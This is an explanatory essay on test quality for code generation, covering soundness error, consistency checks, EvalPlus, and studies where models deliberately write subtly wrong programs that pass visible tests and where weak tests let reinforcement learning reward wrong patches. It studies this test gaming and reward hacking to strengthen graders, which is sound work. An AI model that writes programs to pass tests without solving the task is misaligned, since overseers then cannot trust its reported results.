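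Wrong answers in the tests do more damage as the number of tests grows. Suppose 5% of the expected answers are wrong. A correct program then fails at least one of 17 tests 58% of the time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, analyse this for a system that chooses among N candidate programs by counting how many of K generated tests each one passes. Their counterexample rate, δ, is the probability that a random test fails a wrong program but passes a correct one. It equals qt when all the answers are right. The soundness error, α, is the probability that a test's expected answer is wrong. If at least one candidate is correct and δ is greater than α, the probability of choosing a wrong program is at most

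(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

With two candidates, A and D, n from 1 to 1000, and every answer right, δ is 0.168. The formula then guarantees at least a 95% chance of choosing A after 213 tests. If a random 5% of the answers are wrong, δ falls to about 0.16, because it counts only tests that the correct program passes, and the same guarantee requires 499 tests. Fewer tests are needed in practice because the formula covers the worst case; with perfect answers, 17 are enough. If α is greater than δ, the formula gives no guarantee, and more tests may make the choice worse.

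### Checks that need no stored answers

A tester can also check that the outputs are consistent with each other. The number of primes up to n goes up by one when n is prime and stays the same otherwise, so this function should return `True` for every n from 1 upwards:

```python
def step_is_right(n):
    step = count_primes(n) - count_primes(n - 1)
    return step == (1 if known_prime(n) else 0)
```

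Here `known_prime` is the tester's own check, not the `is_prime` helper from the program under test, which might contain the fault.

| n | Right step | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Version D breaks the rule between 10 and 11, where the count should rise but stays at 4, and again between 11 and 12, where the count rises one step late. For n from 1 to 1000, it breaks the rule 334 times, about twice as often as it gives a wrong count, so eight random checks have a 95% chance of exposing it. Each check calls the function twice, which makes 16 calls in total. That is about the same as the 17 direct tests, but the checks don't need any stored counts.

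The step from 10 to 11 is particularly useful because `count_primes(10)` comes from the table, and the grading tests have already confirmed that value. If a fallback always returned one too many, every step within the fallback would look right, but the step from the table's 4 to the fallback's 6 would be too large.

Looser rules require even less knowledge. For example, a tester can check that the count never falls as n grows without having a list of primes. Version B fails this check because its count drops from 4 to 0 between 10 and 11, and version C fails because its count drops from 49 to 25 between 99 and 100. Version D passes because its count never falls.

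Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, use the term metamorphic relation for a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way. Their example is f(x) = x², where doubling x should multiply the result by four. A stub that always returns 0 obeys this rule, since four times 0 is 0, so a tester should also check at least one input whose correct output is known and nonzero.

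Some relations produce new tests directly. One function in Akhond and Uddin's paper takes a list of numbers, finds the next palindrome after each one, and adds up the results. Reordering the list doesn't change the sum, so a test for [123, 121, 999] supplies the right answer for [123, 999, 121]. A program that had stored the answer under the original list would have no entry for the new one and would have to use its fallback. In this example, changes like this one turned 4 tests into 15 and raised coverage from 85% to 97%. Akhond and Uddin still run each new test on a correct program before accepting it, so the relation helps choose inputs but doesn't replace the oracle.

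### Extra tests on published benchmarks

EvalPlus shows how many passing solutions can fail a larger set of tests. For each HumanEval problem, it prompted ChatGPT for about 30 interesting inputs, then made small changes to them, such as adding or subtracting 1 from a number or removing an item from a list. It took the expected outputs from the reference solutions, after correcting errors in them. With about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher on the larger set. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the problems and tests are still in use.

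The researchers then asked how few of the extra tests would work as well as the full set. They selected small sets by different criteria and ran GPT-4's answers on each set.

| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests that add branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests that kill more mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus tests that other models' wrong programs fail | 13.8 | 78.7% |
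| Plus tests selected by all three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All extra tests | over 760 | 76.2% |

About six well-chosen tests were nearly as effective as 750. Coverage was the least useful basis for choosing them, and other models' mistakes were the most useful, presumably because models tend to go wrong in the same places.

More recently, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) produced such mistakes on purpose in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*. They gave five language models a problem, its correct solution and its original tests, and asked for a subtly wrong program that still passed those tests. They then ran each program on the EvalPlus tests to check whether it was wrong. At its first attempt, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems and on 299 of 378 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. When it couldn't see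 the tests, it succeeded on only 20 of the HumanEval problems. A standard mutation tool made 2,841 mutants of the same solutions, of which 126 passed the original tests and failed an extra one. With up to three attempts and feedback on each, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 163 of the 164 HumanEval problems.

For nearly every problem in a leading benchmark, a model that can see the original tests can write a wrong program that passes them. This doesn't mean that models often write such programs when asked for a correct one. The instructions ruled out arbitrary special values and complete rewrites, so most of these programs probably resemble version D more than version B.

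These faults were hard to find with random tests. In most settings, the typical wrong program failed between 10% and 30% of the extra tests. If a program fails 10% of the tests, ten random tests have a 65% chance of exposing it, and 29 have a 95% chance.

Even the extended tests missed some faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs for 65 problems passed every test, but one of the researchers read all 65 and judged that 49 contained real bugs, 9 were equivalent to the correct solution, and 7 depended on an ambiguity in the task. One problem, for example, asks how many times one string occurs in another, and no test uses an empty string. Nobody independently checked these judgements.

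*SWE-ABS* (2026) applies a similar method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. *SWE-ABS* first adds tests for code that the original tests never run, then has a model write wrong patches that pass and adds tests to reject those. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041).

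### Test quality in reinforcement learning

Weak tests matter more in training than in a benchmark, because the model gets a reward for each wrong program they accept. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 17,861 bug-fixing tasks from three public training sets. The tests in every task had already met the usual standard of failing on the buggy code and passing on the official fix. The researchers had an AI agent write plausible but wrong patches, then ran them through the grader that training would use. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. They explain that the person who writes the tests for a bug fix already has the fix, and writes them to stop the bug from returning, not to reject every wrong solution.

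After the weak tests were strengthened, the trained model did better on new problems but scored lower on the training tasks. A falling training score can therefore be a good sign if the lost marks had gone to wrong programs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Zhang trained a small model on 250 MBPP tasks twice, changing only the tests that set the reward. The first run used the three or so original tests per task, and the second used about 105 extra tests from EvalPlus instead. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

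Zhang argues that the small model was rewarded for mistakes it was already making before training, rather than learning to exploit the weak tests. The rate of those mistakes didn't grow. He limits the claim to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. The experiments on Countdown-Code suggest that larger models with longer training might behave differently.

The method of his that uses the least compute could be the most useful. Before any training, he sampled 16 attempts per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

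Other researchers have tried to write better tests for training. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes faulty programs, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. It then generates tests that make these programs fail and selects a varied set. A model trained with the resulting test set, RobustTests, scored 68.39 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.25 to 66.21 for training with four other test sets. About half a point of the gain came from giving partial credit for passing some tests.

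That selection rule excludes faulty programs that pass all the existing tests, the kind that stored answers produce. The new tests may still catch some of them, but the method doesn't target them. Kiele and colleagues start with these programs.

Xu and colleagues train one model both to solve problems and to write tests. At first, they reward a test if its expected answer matches the reference solution. That reward alone encourages trivial tests, so they later reward only tests that the reference solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. When training started with the harder goal, their smaller model got almost no reward for long periods. After the two-stage training, their larger model solved 37% of LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt, up from 29%. It reached 49% when it used its own tests to choose among 32 attempts.

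### Why a failed held-out test does not prove intent

A program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one may still be correct, because the held-out test may be wrong. The tests generated in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) accepted 91.4% of correct solutions and rejected 87.8% of incorrect ones. At those rates, if 70% of solutions are correct, nearly one in five of the solutions that fail is correct.

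Tests for real software have the same problem. In the first version of SWE-ABS, 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that depended on details of the official fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked at SWE-bench tasks whose tests seemed to require more than the task description did. When it relaxed those requirements and regraded patches that had failed, at least 64% of them passed. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives an example in which three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did what the task required but failed a check on an older data format that they still accepted. All three passed once the tests were repaired. In another example, a wrong patch passed the original tests but failed the repaired ones.

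A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but its author may have made an honest mistake. Five of HumanEval's reference solutions missed an edge case, though the people who wrote them had no reason to cheat. In his MBPP experiment, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed a real bug in about 48%. These wrong programs looked like honest attempts. In the largest group, none of the 55 distinct programs showed any sign of cheating.

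A program can fail hidden tests because of an ordinary bug, so Khalifa and colleagues didn't count every program that failed theirs as a hack. The gap that SpecBench measures between visible and held-out scores also includes failures caused by ordinary bugs.

The number of failures is some evidence of the kind of fault, but it doesn't settle the question. Version B fails almost every new test and version D fails about one in six, yet B may still be an oversight, and D's fallback may have been written in a hurry by someone who copied the stored answers and wanted the code to look complete. To tell an oversight from copying, a reviewer has to look at how the author worked, using evidence such as code comments, earlier drafts or an agent's log.
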